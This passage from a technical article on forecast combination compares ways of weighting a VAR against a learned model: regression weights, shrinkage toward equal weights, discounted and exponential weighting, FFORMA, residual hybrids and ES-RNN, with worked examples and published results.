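The learned model's weight is the coefficient from regressing the VAR's error (the actual value minus the VAR's forecast) on the learned model's forecast minus the VAR's. The weight is positive if the VAR's forecast tends to be too low when the learned model's forecast is higher.

This scheme accounts for both the average size of the errors and their correlation, but not for the uncertainty in its estimates of them. It suits a long validation record and two models whose accuracy differs enough for the correlation to matter.

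### Regression on the component forecasts

Granger and Ramanathan proposed in 1984 to estimate the weights by regressing past outcomes on past forecasts. They considered three versions, which for two forecasts are

$$\begin{aligned}
y_t &= w_1 f_{1,t} + w_2 f_{2,t} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad w_1+w_2=1\\
y_t &= w_1 f_{1,t} + w_2 f_{2,t} + \varepsilon_t\\
y_t &= w_0 + w_1 f_{1,t} + w_2 f_{2,t} + \varepsilon_t
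\end{aligned}$$

The version whose weights sum to one gives the same estimates as the one-coefficient regression for optimal weights. The version with a constant can correct a blend that is too high or too low on average. Coefficients that need not sum to one can also correct forecasts that swing too far. If an overfitted VAR forecasts movements twice as large as it should, halving its forecasts and adding a suitable constant will help. Weights that sum to one cannot make this correction if the learned model has the same fault. Shrinking the VAR's coefficients is usually a better remedy, because it can use the whole history instead of a few dozen validation errors.

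Dropping the sum-to-one constraint is risky for a series that trends. Suppose both forecasts are perfect, but the estimated weights sum to 0.9 and the regression has no constant. The blend is then 10 too low when the series is at 100 and 15 too low when it is at 150. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (Zou, Vasnev and colleagues, 2025) restates Diebold's argument that, without the constraint, the blend's errors are generally correlated over time if the series is, even when the component forecasts' errors are not. Unconstrained regression weights therefore suit growth rates better than levels.

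In machine learning, training another model to combine out-of-sample forecasts is called stacking, and these regressions are its simplest form. More training data for the combining step doesn't guarantee a better blend. Giudici and colleagues predicted which of 473 bank employees had doubled their salary, using a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a logistic regression. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities. The forest scored 0.1971, the logistic regression 0.2060 and their equal average 0.1953. A stacked model, trained on predictions for employees the component models had not seen, scored 0.1985, slightly worse than the forest alone. These differences are small, and the test set contained only about 140 employees.

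### The forecast combination puzzle

Equal weights often forecast better than estimated optimal weights, even though optimal weights can't do worse in theory. Stock and Watson (2004) called this the forecast combination puzzle. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute it to the error in estimating weights from a limited sample, and support this with simulations and a reanalysis of Stock and Watson's results.

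Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, gave this explanation a formal basis. The usual derivation treats the weight as a fixed number, but an estimated weight $\hat w$ varies from sample to sample. If it is independent of the forecasts and correct on average, the blend's expected squared error is

$$V(w^*) + \text{var}(\hat w)\,D$$

where $D$ is the mean squared difference between the forecasts, 124 in the example. An error in the weight does more damage when the forecasts are far apart. If the weight and the forecasts depend on the same data, the blend can also be biased even though neither forecast is. There is then no guarantee that it will beat equal weights or even its own components.

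The size of the loss follows from the one-coefficient regression. With $T$ independent validation errors, the variance of its estimate is about $V(w^*)/(T D)$. Multiplying by $D$ gives a cost of

$$\frac{V(w^*)}{T} = \frac{87.1}{T}$$

The optimal weight improves on equal weights by 3.9, so the estimated weight breaks even with them at $T = 87.1/3.9$, or about 22 validation errors. Its standard error is then 0.18, equal to the distance between the optimal weight and one half. A small-sample correction for Gaussian errors raises the break-even sample size to about 24.

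For any two forecasts with independent, unbiased errors, the same calculation gives

$$T \approx \frac{4\,s_1^2 s_2^2\,(1-\rho^2)}{(s_2^2-s_1^2)^2}$$

The number of past errors needed for estimated weights to beat equal weights depends most on the gap in accuracy. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about 315 if the weaker forecast's error standard deviation is 5% higher, 82 if it is 10% higher and 22 if it is 20% higher. At 50%, only about four are needed, but that is because equal weights do so badly that the VAR alone easily beats them.

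A higher correlation between the two models' errors lowers this number, because equal weights then perform worse relative to the optimal weights. Beating the better model alone can require many more errors. At a correlation of 0.75, the optimal blend improves on the VAR by only 1.6, and it takes about 63 errors to estimate the weight accurately enough for the blend to match the VAR.

When errors are correlated from one date to the next, each new error adds less information, so the break-even number rises. If the blend's errors and the difference between the forecasts both have a correlation of 0.5 from one date to the next, and that correlation fades geometrically over longer gaps, the forecaster needs 37 errors instead of 22. At 0.8, the number is about 100. Forecasts several periods ahead nearly always have this problem, because consecutive forecasts miss many of the same shocks. The 33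 four-week-ahead errors from a 96-week history may be worth fewer than 15 independent ones.

Combining more forecasts also raises the break-even point. Five forecasts have four free weights, so the accuracy lost by estimating them is about four times as large, and the break-even point rises to about 89 errors if the possible gain is still 3.9. Regressing the outcome on two forecasts and a constant requires estimating three coefficients, which raises the break-even point to about 67 errors if the true weights sum to one.

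### Ignoring the correlation

Smith and Wallis also support the common advice to ignore the covariances between errors when estimating weights. In the example, a large-sample approximation shows that estimating inverse-MSE weights adds about $22/T$ to the MSE, a quarter of what estimating optimal weights adds. Inverse-MSE weights match equal weights when estimated from about seven past errors. Even with perfect estimates, however, their MSE is 0.9 higher than that of the optimal weights, so optimal weights do better once about 69 past errors are available.

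This makes the break-even point of 22 errors less useful than it seems, because between 22 and 69 errors, estimated optimal weights beat equal weights but inverse-MSE weights beat both. Wang and colleagues review older comparisons across many series and horizons, which also found that combinations that ignored correlations did better than those that estimated them.

### Other explanations of the puzzle

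In a rival account, *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that in large samples, the first-order variability in the usual test of forecast accuracy comes from estimating the component models, not the weights. This variability can easily hide large differences between weighting schemes, so researchers who find no significant advantage for estimated weights may be using a test that could not have detected one.

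This line of work and that of Claeskens and colleagues can both be right, although Wang and colleagues describe them as opposed. The error added by estimating a weight shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, while the noise in a measured difference in MSE shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. The added error can therefore exceed the gain when $T$ is small, yet become negligible relative to the noise when $T$ is large. In the example, even if the models and weights had no estimation error, a forecaster would need about 365 independent test errors for the advantage of 3.9 to reach two standard errors.

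Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, consider estimation error only part of the explanation. They distinguish combining for adaptation, which aims to match the best component when it is not known which one that is, from combining for improvement, which aims to beat every component. A method designed for one aim can do badly at the other. If a neural network is much better than the VAR, a scheme that quickly moves all the weight to the network works well, and equal weights make the forecast less accurate. If the two are equally good but make different errors, the same scheme loses the gain from averaging. They therefore treat the simple average as another candidate forecast. For a VAR and a learned model, past performance would then set the weights on the VAR, the learned model and their simple average.

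Errors that persist over time may explain another part of the puzzle, because optimal weights are not designed to capture this pattern. Liu and Vasnev used a survey of US professional forecasters to test a correction for the predictable part of the errors in combined forecasts. The correction made optimal weights competitive where they had performed poorly, and a coefficient of around 0.5 was a robust starting point for correcting the simple average.

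Structural change can produce the forecast combination puzzle even when the validation record is long. *Bias–Variance Aware Integration of Judgmental Forecasts and Statistical Models* (Blanc, 2016) gives the example of a company whose forecaster leaves. A model estimated from the old forecaster's errors can then make the new forecaster's predictions worse. The same can happen when an analyst replaces a network or changes its settings, because the old validation errors no longer describe the model in use. The analyst can solve this by rerunning the rolling-origin test with the new model, but can't do the same for a human forecaster.

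### Shrinking toward equal weights

The forecaster doesn't have to choose between equal and estimated weights. A compromise keeps a share $a$ of the estimated weight's distance from one half:

$$w_a = \tfrac12 + a\,(\hat w - \tfrac12)$$

Blanc and Setzer (2020), in *Bias–Variance Trade-Off and Shrinkage of Weights in Forecast Combination*, analyse this compromise in terms of bias and variance. Equal weights have no variance from estimation but are biased because they ignore the training data. Optimal weights have the opposite problem. In the example, the expected MSE above the minimum of 87.1 is

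$$(1-a)^2\cdot 3.9 + a^2\cdot\frac{87.1}{T}$$

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. The sum is smallest at

$$a = \frac{3.9}{3.9 + 87.1/T}$$

With 22 errors, the best share is one half. At that share, the shrunken weight has an expected MSE of 89.1, compared with about 91 for both equal weights and the fully estimated weight. The table gives the large-sample approximation for other numbers of errors.

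| Validation errors | Equal | Inverse-MSE | Estimated optimal | Shrunken optimal | Best share $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.0 | 90.2 | 95.8 | 89.8 | 0.31 |
| 22 | 91.0 | 89.0 | 91.1 | 89.1 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 91.0 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 88.3 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 91.0 | 88.3 | 88.0 | 87.8 | 0.82 |

With ten errors, the approximation understates the MSE of the estimated optimal weight, which would be about 98 after the small-sample correction. The MSEs in the column for shrunken weights are also somewhat optimistic because the best share depends on the true gain of 3.9, which the forecaster doesn't know. Inverse-MSE weights do almost as well and don't depend on knowing the gain. If the forecaster can't estimate the share reliably, one half is a reasonable default for a few dozen errors.

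Blanc and Setzer derived the best share for the general case and tested it on professional forecasts for the US economy. These data probably violated common theoretical assumptions about the distribution of errors. When the assumptions held, for instance after the training data were standardised, their method improved on both equal and optimal weights.

When many forecasts are combined, the best weight for some may be zero. Wang and colleagues describe a two-step method by Diebold and Shin (2019) that first uses a lasso penalty to set some weights to zero and then shrinks the remaining weights toward equality. This method suits a pool of many VARs, ARIMA models and networks. With just one VAR and one learned model, the lasso step can only keep both or drop one.

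### What constraints on the weights do

Constraining the weights is another way to reduce variance. Zou and colleagues compared the common constraints in theory, including requiring the weights to sum to one, to lie between zero and one, or both. Tighter constraints generally increase bias and reduce variance. For regression weights, they proved that variance is highest with a constant, lower with unrestricted weights and no constant, and lowest when the weights sum to one. These results take the component forecasts as given and assume that the best possible forecast is a linear combination of them, plus a constant in some cases.

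Constraints cannot improve the fit on the data used to estimate the weights. Whatever the true weights are, the regression with a constant fits at least as well as the others, and the one with both constraints fits no better than any of them. A forecaster who compares schemes on the validation errors that set the weights will therefore tend to pick the most flexible scheme, which repeats the mistake of using training errors. Comparing the schemes fairly requires errors from later dates.

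Zou and colleagues also derived upper limits on the expected squared error. The limit is finite when the weights lie between zero and one, but infinite when they are unrestricted or only have to sum to one. A finite limit rules out extremely large expected errors but is a poor guide to the typical error. With two models, there is a simpler argument for restricting the weights. If they lie between zero and one and sum to one, the combined forecast always lies between the two individual forecasts, so its error at any date can't exceed the larger of theirs. The restriction misses the gain available when the optimal weight is negative, but that gain was only about 2% in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9.

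### Unrestricted stacking on professional forecasts

Su, Guo and Zhang (2026) show in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* how badly unrestricted weights can do. They combined a US survey panel's forecasts of nominal GDP growth, the change in unemployment and consumer price inflation from 2000 to mid-2025. For each quarter, the weighting schemes could use data from the preceding 16 quarters. One scheme, stacking, used ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients toward zero but lets them be negative and sum to any number. They measured error as the root mean squared error divided by that of a no-change forecast, averaged over forecasts for the current and next quarters.

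| Change in error relative to the simple mean | GDP growth | Unemployment | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | +72% | +67% | +43% |
| Inverse-variance weights | +0.3% | −4.2% | +3.7% |
| Regularised ensemble | −4.1% | −5.7% | −2.5% |

Stacking did have the lowest error of any method for unemployment one quarter ahead, at 2.52 against 2.71 for the simple mean. But for unemployment in the current quarter, its error was 3.37, against 0.81 for the simple mean. This inconsistency is typical of a method with high variance.

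Su and colleagues' own method, the regularised ensemble, chooses weights between zero and one that sum to one. One version minimises

$$\sum_i w_i^2\,(f_i-\bar f)^2 + \kappa\sum_i (w_i-s_i)^2$$

where $\bar f$ is the average of the current forecasts, $s_i$ are weights based on past errors, and $\kappa$ sets the influence of the past. The first term reduces the weight of forecasters who are currently far from the average, and the second pulls the weights toward those with good records. The published results average six variants of this idea.

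They also tested the methods on Walmart sales, using submissions by the top teams in the M5 forecasting competition. They fitted each scheme to 21 days of past forecasts and tested it on seven days.

| Teams in the pool | Simple mean | Inverse-variance | Stacking | Best team so far | Regularised ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.348 | 0.347 | 0.430 | 0.381 | 0.340 |
| 10 | 0.353 | 0.352 | 0.560 | 0.396 | 0.337 |
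| 15 | 0.351 | 0.348 | 0.935 | 0.397 | 0.335 |
| 20 | 0.354 | 0.351 | 2.314 | 0.390 | 0.339 |
| 50 | 0.368 | 0.361 | 0.788 | 0.387 | 0.345 |

Stacking did worst with 20 teams, when it had almost as many coefficients as days. Picking the team with the best record for each series was also worse than the simple mean, with errors 5% to 13% higher. Inverse-variance weights helped slightly at every pool size, unlike in the survey, where the panel kept changing and past accuracy was a less reliable guide.

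Stacking would do less harm with just a VAR and a learned model, since two forecasts and a constant need only three coefficients. With 16 independent errors, the example's expected MSE would be about 109, using the least-squares formula applied earlier to the VAR. That is 20% higher than with equal weights (9% higher in root mean squared error) and still worse than the VAR alone.

The gains from the regularised ensemble don't carry over directly to two models either. Two forecasts are always equally far from their average, so the method can't identify one of them as the outlier. Minimising the formula above for two forecasts gives

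$$w_i = \frac{d^2\cdot\tfrac12 + \kappa\, s_i}{d^2+\kappa}$$

where $d$ is half the gap between the forecasts. For a pair, this version of the method is simply shrinkage toward equal weights, with more shrinkage at dates when the models disagree more. That is a sensible property, because an error in the weight costs most when the forecasts are far apart.

Su and colleagues report that, in the survey results, weights from the full covariance matrix did significantly worse than weights that assume the same correlation between every pair of forecasters. Blanc and Setzer's shrinkage also did worse than these common-correlation weights. Assuming a common correlation greatly reduces the number of estimates needed for a large pool, but not for two forecasts, which have only one correlation.

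### A rule for two models

The choice of weights for one VAR and one learned model depends mainly on the number of validation errors, adjusted for their correlation over time, and on the gap between the models' root mean squared errors (RMSEs). Before choosing them, the forecaster should correct each model's mean error if the record is long enough to estimate it.

| Independent validation errors | Weaker RMSE up to 10% higher | 10% to 30% higher | Over 30% higher |
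|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | Equal weights | Equal weights | Equal weights, unless one model is plainly failing |
| 10 to 70 | Equal weights | Inverse-MSE weights | Better model alone |
| Over 70 | Equal or inverse-MSE weights | Optimal weights between 0 and 1, partly shrunk | Optimal weights between 0 and 1, partly shrunk |

The boundaries are approximate and assume an error correlation of about 0.5. With ten errors, the ratio of the two RMSEs has a standard error of about 27%, so a measured gap of 30% is weak evidence that the models differ in accuracy. With a longer record, the forecaster should also compare the error correlation with the limits for each scheme. If the correlation is clearly above the ratio of the smaller error standard deviation to the larger, the better model should get all the weight.

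## More elaborate combinations: changing weights and learning from the VAR's errors

A fixed weight suits two models whose relative accuracy stays the same. It is too crude if the VAR is better one week ahead and the learned model is better four weeks ahead, if the VAR forecasts employment well and interest rates badly, or if a structural break reverses the ranking of the two models. A forecaster can then let the weights vary, or stop averaging and train the learned model to predict the VAR's errors. Both options require more estimates from the same short record.

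### Separate weights for regimes, horizons and series

In the earlier example, with error standard deviations of 10 and 12 and a correlation of 0.5, estimating the optimal weight from $T$ errors adds about $87.1/T$ to the MSE. With 36 errors that is 2.4. If the forecaster splits the record into two regimes of 18 weeks, such as recession and expansion, estimating a weight for each adds 4.8. A single weight still adds 2.4, plus $124\,(g/2)^2$ if it lies halfway between two optimal weights that are $g$ apart. Separate weights therefore lower the MSE only if the two optimal weights differ by more than about 0.28.

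Using separate weights for each horizon does not shorten the record available for estimating them, because each horizon has its own errors. Pooling errors across horizons would add little information, because those errors are correlated.

There is also a middle course. Thompson, Qian and Vasnev (2022), in *Flexible global forecast combinations*, estimate a weight for every variable and horizon but penalise its distance from a common weight. For two forecasts, the solution is

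$$w_k = \frac{D_k\,\hat w_k + 2\kappa\,\bar w}{D_k + 2\kappa}$$

where $\hat w_k$ is the weight estimated for task $k$ alone, $\bar w$ is the common weight, $D_k$ is the mean squared difference between the two forecasts, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. If two horizons have separate estimates of 0.2 and 0.6, $D_k$ is 124 for both and $\kappa$ is 62, the weights become 0.3 and 0.5. In simulations and on a European Central Bank survey of professional forecasters, neither fully separate nor fully common weights were always best, and something in between usually forecast most accurately.

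*FACTS-MAS*, which forecasts weekly housing inventory in 15 US metropolitan areas, uses separate weights for a regime only if that regime contains at least 13 distinct validation weeks. In the example above, 13 errors would still be too few for estimated optimal weights. In the backtest, the combined forecast for four weeks ahead had an average percentage error of 2.1%, half that of a no-change forecast, but it was no more accurate than a single exponential-smoothing model with a damped trend.

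### Discounting old errors

To let the weights change over time, the forecaster can make recent errors count for more. Bates and Granger already proposed this in 1969. In one of the versions that Wang and colleagues list, the weights are inversely proportional to a discounted sum of squared errors, which the forecaster can update each period:

$$S_{i,t} = \delta\,S_{i,t-1} + e_{i,t}^2, \qquad w_{i,t+1} = \frac{1/S_{i,t}}{\sum_j 1/S_{j,t}}$$

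With a discount factor $\delta$ of 1, these are ordinary inverse-MSE weights. An error loses half its influence in about seven periods when $\delta$ is 0.9, and in one period when it is 0.5. A rolling window, which drops all errors older than a set number of periods, has a similar effect.

Discounting older errors makes the estimate noisier. With a discount factor of $\delta$, the average of squared errors is about as precise as a plain average of $(1+\delta)/(1-\delta)$ independent ones, which is 19 for a factor of 0.9 and only 3 for 0.5. In the earlier example, inverse-MSE weights needed about seven errors to match equal weights, so a factor below 0.75 would do more harm than good there unless the models' accuracy was changing. Wang and colleagues report that discounted weights work quite poorly when the process is stable.

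Discounting also adjusts the weights late at longer horizons, because the error of a four-week-ahead forecast cannot be measured until four weeks after the forecast.

### Exponential weighting

Online learning, a branch of machine learning that makes decisions one period at a time, has its own update rule. After each period, every forecast's weight shrinks according to its latest loss $\ell_{i,t}$, for example its squared error:

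$$w_{i,t+1} = \frac{w_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{i,t}}}{\sum_j w_{j,t}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{j,t}}}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how quickly the weights move. Researchers judge such rules by regret, which *Adaptive time series forecasting with markovian variance switching* (2024) defines as the blend's total loss minus that of one of its component forecasts:

$$R_T(k) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\ell_t - \ell_{k,t})$$

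For convex losses between 0 and 1 and a well-chosen $\eta$, the regret against the best of $K$ forecasts is at most $\sqrt{T\ln K/2}$. With two forecasts and 96 weeks, the bound is 5.8 in total, or 0.06 a week. The guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one with structural breaks.

Exponential weighting guarantees only that the blend will do nearly as well as the best single forecast. Qian and colleagues call this adaptation, as distinct from improvement, which means beating the best single forecast. Suppose two models have independent Gaussian errors with a variance of 1. They are equally good, so the best weight on each is one half. But after 100 periods, the gap between their total squared errors has a standard deviation of 20, and with a learning rate of $\eta = 0.5$, a gap of that size gives one model practically all the weight. Variants designed to do nearly as well as the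 best fixed average avoid this problem.

A second weakness is slow recovery. If a model has been worse for a long time, its weight is so close to zero that it needs many good periods to regain influence. The fixed-share rule prevents this by dividing a small share $\alpha$ of the total weight equally among the models after every update.

Forecasters of energy demand have used these rules most. *Operational thermal load forecasting in district heating networks using machine learning* (2017) found that fixed share did as well as a rule that needs no tuning because it sets its own learning rates. *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (2012) extends exponential weighting to component forecasts that are available only in some periods, which would suit a VAR whose inputs sometimes arrive late. According to *Hierarchical transfer learning with applications for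 electricity load forecasting* (2021), two of the top three teams in a competition to forecast a city's electricity demand during a Covid lockdown combined their forecasts online.

### A level shift over five periods

In the earlier example, a series that has averaged 2 shifts permanently to 5, and the VAR's coefficient on the last value is 0.5. For simplicity, the series has no other shocks in the five periods starting with the shift. The VAR misses by 3 in the period of the shift and by 1.5 in every period after it. Suppose the learned model also misses by 3 in the period of the shift, but then by 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 in the next four. Before the shift, the VAR's MSE was 1 and the learned model's was 2.

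The table shows the weight on the learned model after each period. The fixed-share column uses $\eta = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.05$.

| Period | VAR's squared error | Learned model's squared error | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.5 | Fixed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 (average) | 2 (average) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
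| 3 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

In period 1, the discounted weights move toward one half even though both models missed by the same amount. These weights depend on the ratio of the two models' errors, and a large shared miss brings that ratio closer to one. Exponential weights depend on the difference between the errors, so a shared miss does not change them. The small rise in the last column comes entirely from the fixed share. Without the fixed share, 20 periods at the old MSEs would have reduced the learned model's weight to 0.00005, and five periods after the shift it would still be below 0.002.

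Over periods 2 to 5, the blend has an MSE of 1.47 if its weight stays at one third, 1.25 with a discount factor of 0.9, and 0.98 with a discount factor of 0.5. Faster discounting gives a lower MSE here because the change is real.

Now suppose there is no shift, and the VAR misses by 2 in a period when the learned model misses by only 0.5. If the VAR's errors are Gaussian with a variance of 1, it misses by 2 or more about once in 20 periods. With a discount factor of 0.5, the learned model's weight rises from 0.33 to 0.69, higher than after three periods of the real shift. With a factor of 0.9, it rises only to 0.42. The fast discount responds to an unlucky period as it would to a break, so in a stable series it keeps moving weight to whichever model happened to have the smaller error most recently.

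A forecaster can also respond to a shift by adding the VAR's previous error to each new forecast, which may work better than changing the weights. With this correction, the VAR alone would have had an MSE of 0.56 over periods 2 to 5. In a stable series, however, the correction doubles the error variance, because it carries each period's shock into the next forecast.

### Weights predicted from a series' features: FFORMA

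A forecaster with thousands of series can learn which kinds of series suit which methods. FFORMA (feature-based forecast model averaging) did this for the M4 competition's 100,000 series. *M4 methodology* (Montero-Manso, 2018) describes a pool of nine methods, including ARIMA, exponential smoothing, theta, a small neural network and three variants of the no-change forecast. Each method forecasts each series. Boosted trees then predict a weight for each method from 42 features of the series, such as the strength of its trend and seasonality, its autocorrelations and its length.

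To train the trees, Montero-Manso held back the end of every series, fitted the nine methods to the rest and measured their errors on the part held back. With $F_n$ for the features of series $n$ and $L_{ni}$ for the error of method $i$ on it, the training loss is

$$\sum_n \sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i(F_n)\,L_{ni}, \qquad w_i(F) = \frac{e^{g_i(F)}}{\sum_j e^{g_j(F)}}$$

The trees supply the scores $g_i$, and the second formula turns them into positive weights that sum to one. *FFORMA* (Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) describes the goal as minimising the loss of the weighted combination, but the training loss in the formula is the weighted average of the methods' separate losses. If one method's forecast is 10 too high and another's is 10 too low, their equally weighted average is exactly right, but the training loss, measured as absolute error, is 10 whatever the weights are.

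FFORMA's loss leaves out the disagreement term in the earlier identity for a blend's error. For series with the same features, the loss is lowest when all the weight goes to the method with the lowest expected error. The weights stay mixed only because training stops before reaching that point. Montero-Manso chose settings that scored slightly worse than the best in cross-validation but were less likely to overfit.

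FFORMA came second in M4, which scored methods on a metric where 1 matches a simple benchmark and lower is better. Ankile and Krange (2022), in *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation*, list scores of 0.838 for FFORMA, 0.897 for theta (the best single method) and 1.040 for a simple average. They also write that FFORMA's loss was 14% below that of an equal average of its nine methods, which would put that average at about 0.97. Either score is poor for an average, probably in large part because the pool includes three no-change variants. On a sample of monthly M4 series, the equal average of theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA described earlier scored 0.868. Much of FFORMA's advantage over equal weights may therefore come from giving weak methods little weight, and a forecaster could also do this by leaving them out.

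If the best weights for each series had been known in advance, FFORMA's pool of methods would have achieved a MASE of 0.944 instead of 1.551. Most of that gap probably comes from luck that no feature could predict. Ankile and Krange's version, which used 14 methods and extra features extracted by a neural network, improved the competition score only to 0.830.

Feature-based weights are of little use to a forecaster with one short history. The trees need many varied series, although *Forecasting large collections of time series* (Li, Li and Kang, 2023) describes ways to simulate them. Each of the 42 features also describes a single series, so none measures whether income helps to forecast consumption. The features therefore don't directly show when a VAR is worth using.

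Li and colleagues also describe a version that replaces these features with the disagreement between each pair of forecasts, divided by the total over all pairs. This avoids estimating features from a short history and works for a large pool of forecasts. With only a VAR and a learned model, there is one pair, so its share is always 1 and the feature contains no information.

### Training the learned model on the VAR's errors

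The main alternative to averaging is to fit the linear model first and train the learned model on what it missed. Zhang (2003), in *Time series forecasting using a hybrid ARIMA and neural network model*, popularised this approach. It treats a series as the sum of a linear part and a nonlinear part. With a VAR in place of ARIMA, the steps are

$$r_t = y_t - \hat L_t, \qquad \hat r_t = f(r_{t-1},\dots,r_{t-q}), \qquad \hat y_t = \hat L_t + \hat r_t$$

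where $\hat L_t$ is the VAR's forecast, $r_t$ its error, and $f$ a neural network that predicts the next error from past ones. If the VAR forecasts growth of 1.0% and the network expects it to be 0.3 points too low, the hybrid forecasts 1.3%.

A blend can be written in a similar form, $f_1 + w(f_2 - f_1)$, where $f_1$ is the VAR's forecast. Both methods correct the VAR, but the blend applies only a fraction $w$ of the difference, while Zhang's hybrid applies the predicted error in full. If $e$ is the VAR's error, the correction changes the MSE by

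$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[e\,\hat r]$$

The correction lowers the MSE only if the slope from regressing the VAR's actual errors on the predicted ones, without a constant, is above one half. If the VAR's errors are pure noise with a variance of 100, and the predicted errors vary around zero with a variance of 9, the correction raises the MSE from 100 to 109. The forecaster can estimate the slope from a rolling-origin test and multiply the correction by it, so that the slope works like a blending weight.

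The method assumes that the two parts add together and that the VAR's errors contain a pattern. Taskaya-Temizel and Casey argue in *A Comparative Study of Autoregressive Neural Network Hybrids* that neither is guaranteed. To see what can go wrong, suppose consumption growth falls after a fall in income but doesn't respond to a rise. A line fitted to three equally common cases gives the following, in percentage points.

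| Income growth | Consumption growth next quarter | Fitted line | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.6 | −1.33 | −0.27 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.53 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.27 | −0.27 |

Fitting the line first makes the learned model's task harder. A decision tree fitted directly to consumption growth needs one split, on whether income fell, but a tree fitted to the line's errors needs two, because those errors are negative at both ends and positive in the middle. Zhang's network would do even worse, because its only inputs are past errors. If income growth is unrelated from one quarter to the next, those errors contain no information about the latest income figure, so the network cannot find the threshold.

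In other cases, fitting the linear model first makes the machine-learning model's task easier. *Load Forecasting in the Era of Smart Grids* (2025) argues that removing the linear pattern leaves a simpler problem and may reduce overfitting. The argument is most plausible when tree-based models forecast a trending series, because the linear model captures the trend and leaves errors that stay within a stable range.

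The hybrid also keeps any VAR mistakes that don't appear in the VAR's training errors. If the VAR is overfitted, a model trained on those errors will learn little about the errors the VAR makes on new data. Training on errors from a rolling-origin test avoids this problem, but a 96-week history provides only 36 of them. A break causes a similar problem. If the VAR's errors were unpredictable before the level shift in the five-period example, the model will have learned a correction of about zero, and the hybrid will keep missing by about 1.5.

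One remedy is to give the learned model more inputs. *Improving forecasting accuracy of time series data* (2018) describes a version by Khashei and Bijari in which the network receives the original data and the linear forecast as well as the linear model's errors. The network produces the final forecast, so the method no longer assumes that the forecast is a sum of linear and nonlinear parts, but it has more parameters to estimate.

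### Mixed results for residual hybrids

Zhang's hybrid beat both ARIMA and a neural network on three well-known series, and later work reported similar gains. *Probabilistic AutoRegressive Neural Networks for Accurate Long-range Forecasting* (2022) cites higher accuracy for such hybrids on epidemic and economic data. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Accuracy Without Losing Interpretability*, combine both ideas in this section. They split a series into components such as trend and seasonality, forecast each one, and use machine-learning models to weight the forecasts and correct their total. They report an 8.8% improvement on sales forecasts at the retailer JD.com and 78% on a public electricity dataset. The large difference suggests that the gain depends heavily on the data and the benchmarks.

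Taskaya-Temizel and Casey found the opposite on nine monthly series of US retail sales and industrial production. Hybrids of a linear autoregression and a neural network did not consistently beat their components, and some did significantly worse. Each test covered only 12 months, so the ranking on any one series is uncertain.

Another of their results may explain why some studies favoured hybrids. They differenced the data and matched the number of inputs to each series' cycles, which gave plain networks with errors 10% to 66% lower than an earlier study had reported for the same series. They appear to have chosen the networks by their test errors, which exaggerates the improvement. Even so, a hybrid can easily look good when compared with a badly prepared network.

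The closest published test of a VAR hybrid also found little gain. In *Hybrid Vector Auto Regression and Tree-Based Ensembles for Energy Load Forecasting*, Guha, Katyayanan and colleagues (2025) fitted a VAR to energy consumption and trained random forests and boosted trees on its errors. The VAR captured most of the patterns, and the trees added a "marginal gain", mainly in more complicated settings. The lowest normalised root mean squared error was 0.698. If they normalised by the standard deviation of the data, even this result left about 49% of the variance unexplained. The trees may have added little because the remaining error was unpredictable, or because they lacked the inputs needed to predict it.

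### ES-RNN: training both parts together

In a residual hybrid, the linear model's coefficients are final before the learned model sees any data. ES-RNN, Slawek Smyl's winning entry in M4, removes that restriction by training exponential smoothing and a recurrent neural network together. Redd, Khin and Marini (2019), in *Fast ES-RNN*, set out the equations. For a series with $m$ periods in a seasonal cycle, and with the network replacing the usual trend term, they are

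$$\begin{aligned}
l_t &= \alpha\,\frac{y_t}{s_{t-m}} + (1-\alpha)\,l_{t-1}\\
s_t &= \gamma\,\frac{y_t}{l_{t-1}} + (1-\gamma)\,s_{t-m}\\
\hat y_{t+h} &= \text{RNN}_h(X_t)\; l_t\; s_{t+h-m}
\end{aligned}$$

Here $l_t$ is the smoothed level, $s_t$ is the seasonal factor, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are smoothing coefficients, and $X_t$ contains recent values divided by the level and their seasonal factors. The last line applies to horizons of up to one cycle. If the level is 200, December's seasonal factor is 1.3 and the network's output is 1.05, the forecast for December is 273.

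Each series has its own smoothing coefficients and initial seasonal factors (14 numbers for monthly data), while many series share the network's weights. Training adjusts all these parameters to reduce the error of the final forecast. Unlike in a residual hybrid, the smoothing coefficients can therefore take values that would be poor for exponential smoothing alone but give the network better inputs.

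ES-RNN scored 0.821 on the M4 metric, ahead of FFORMA. Its percentage error was about 9% lower than the competition benchmark's, which was an equal average of three exponential-smoothing methods. Redd and colleagues put the improvement at 11% on yearly series, 5% on quarterly and 10% on monthly. The yearly series had a median length of only 23 observations, so joint training can work for short histories if there are thousands of them.

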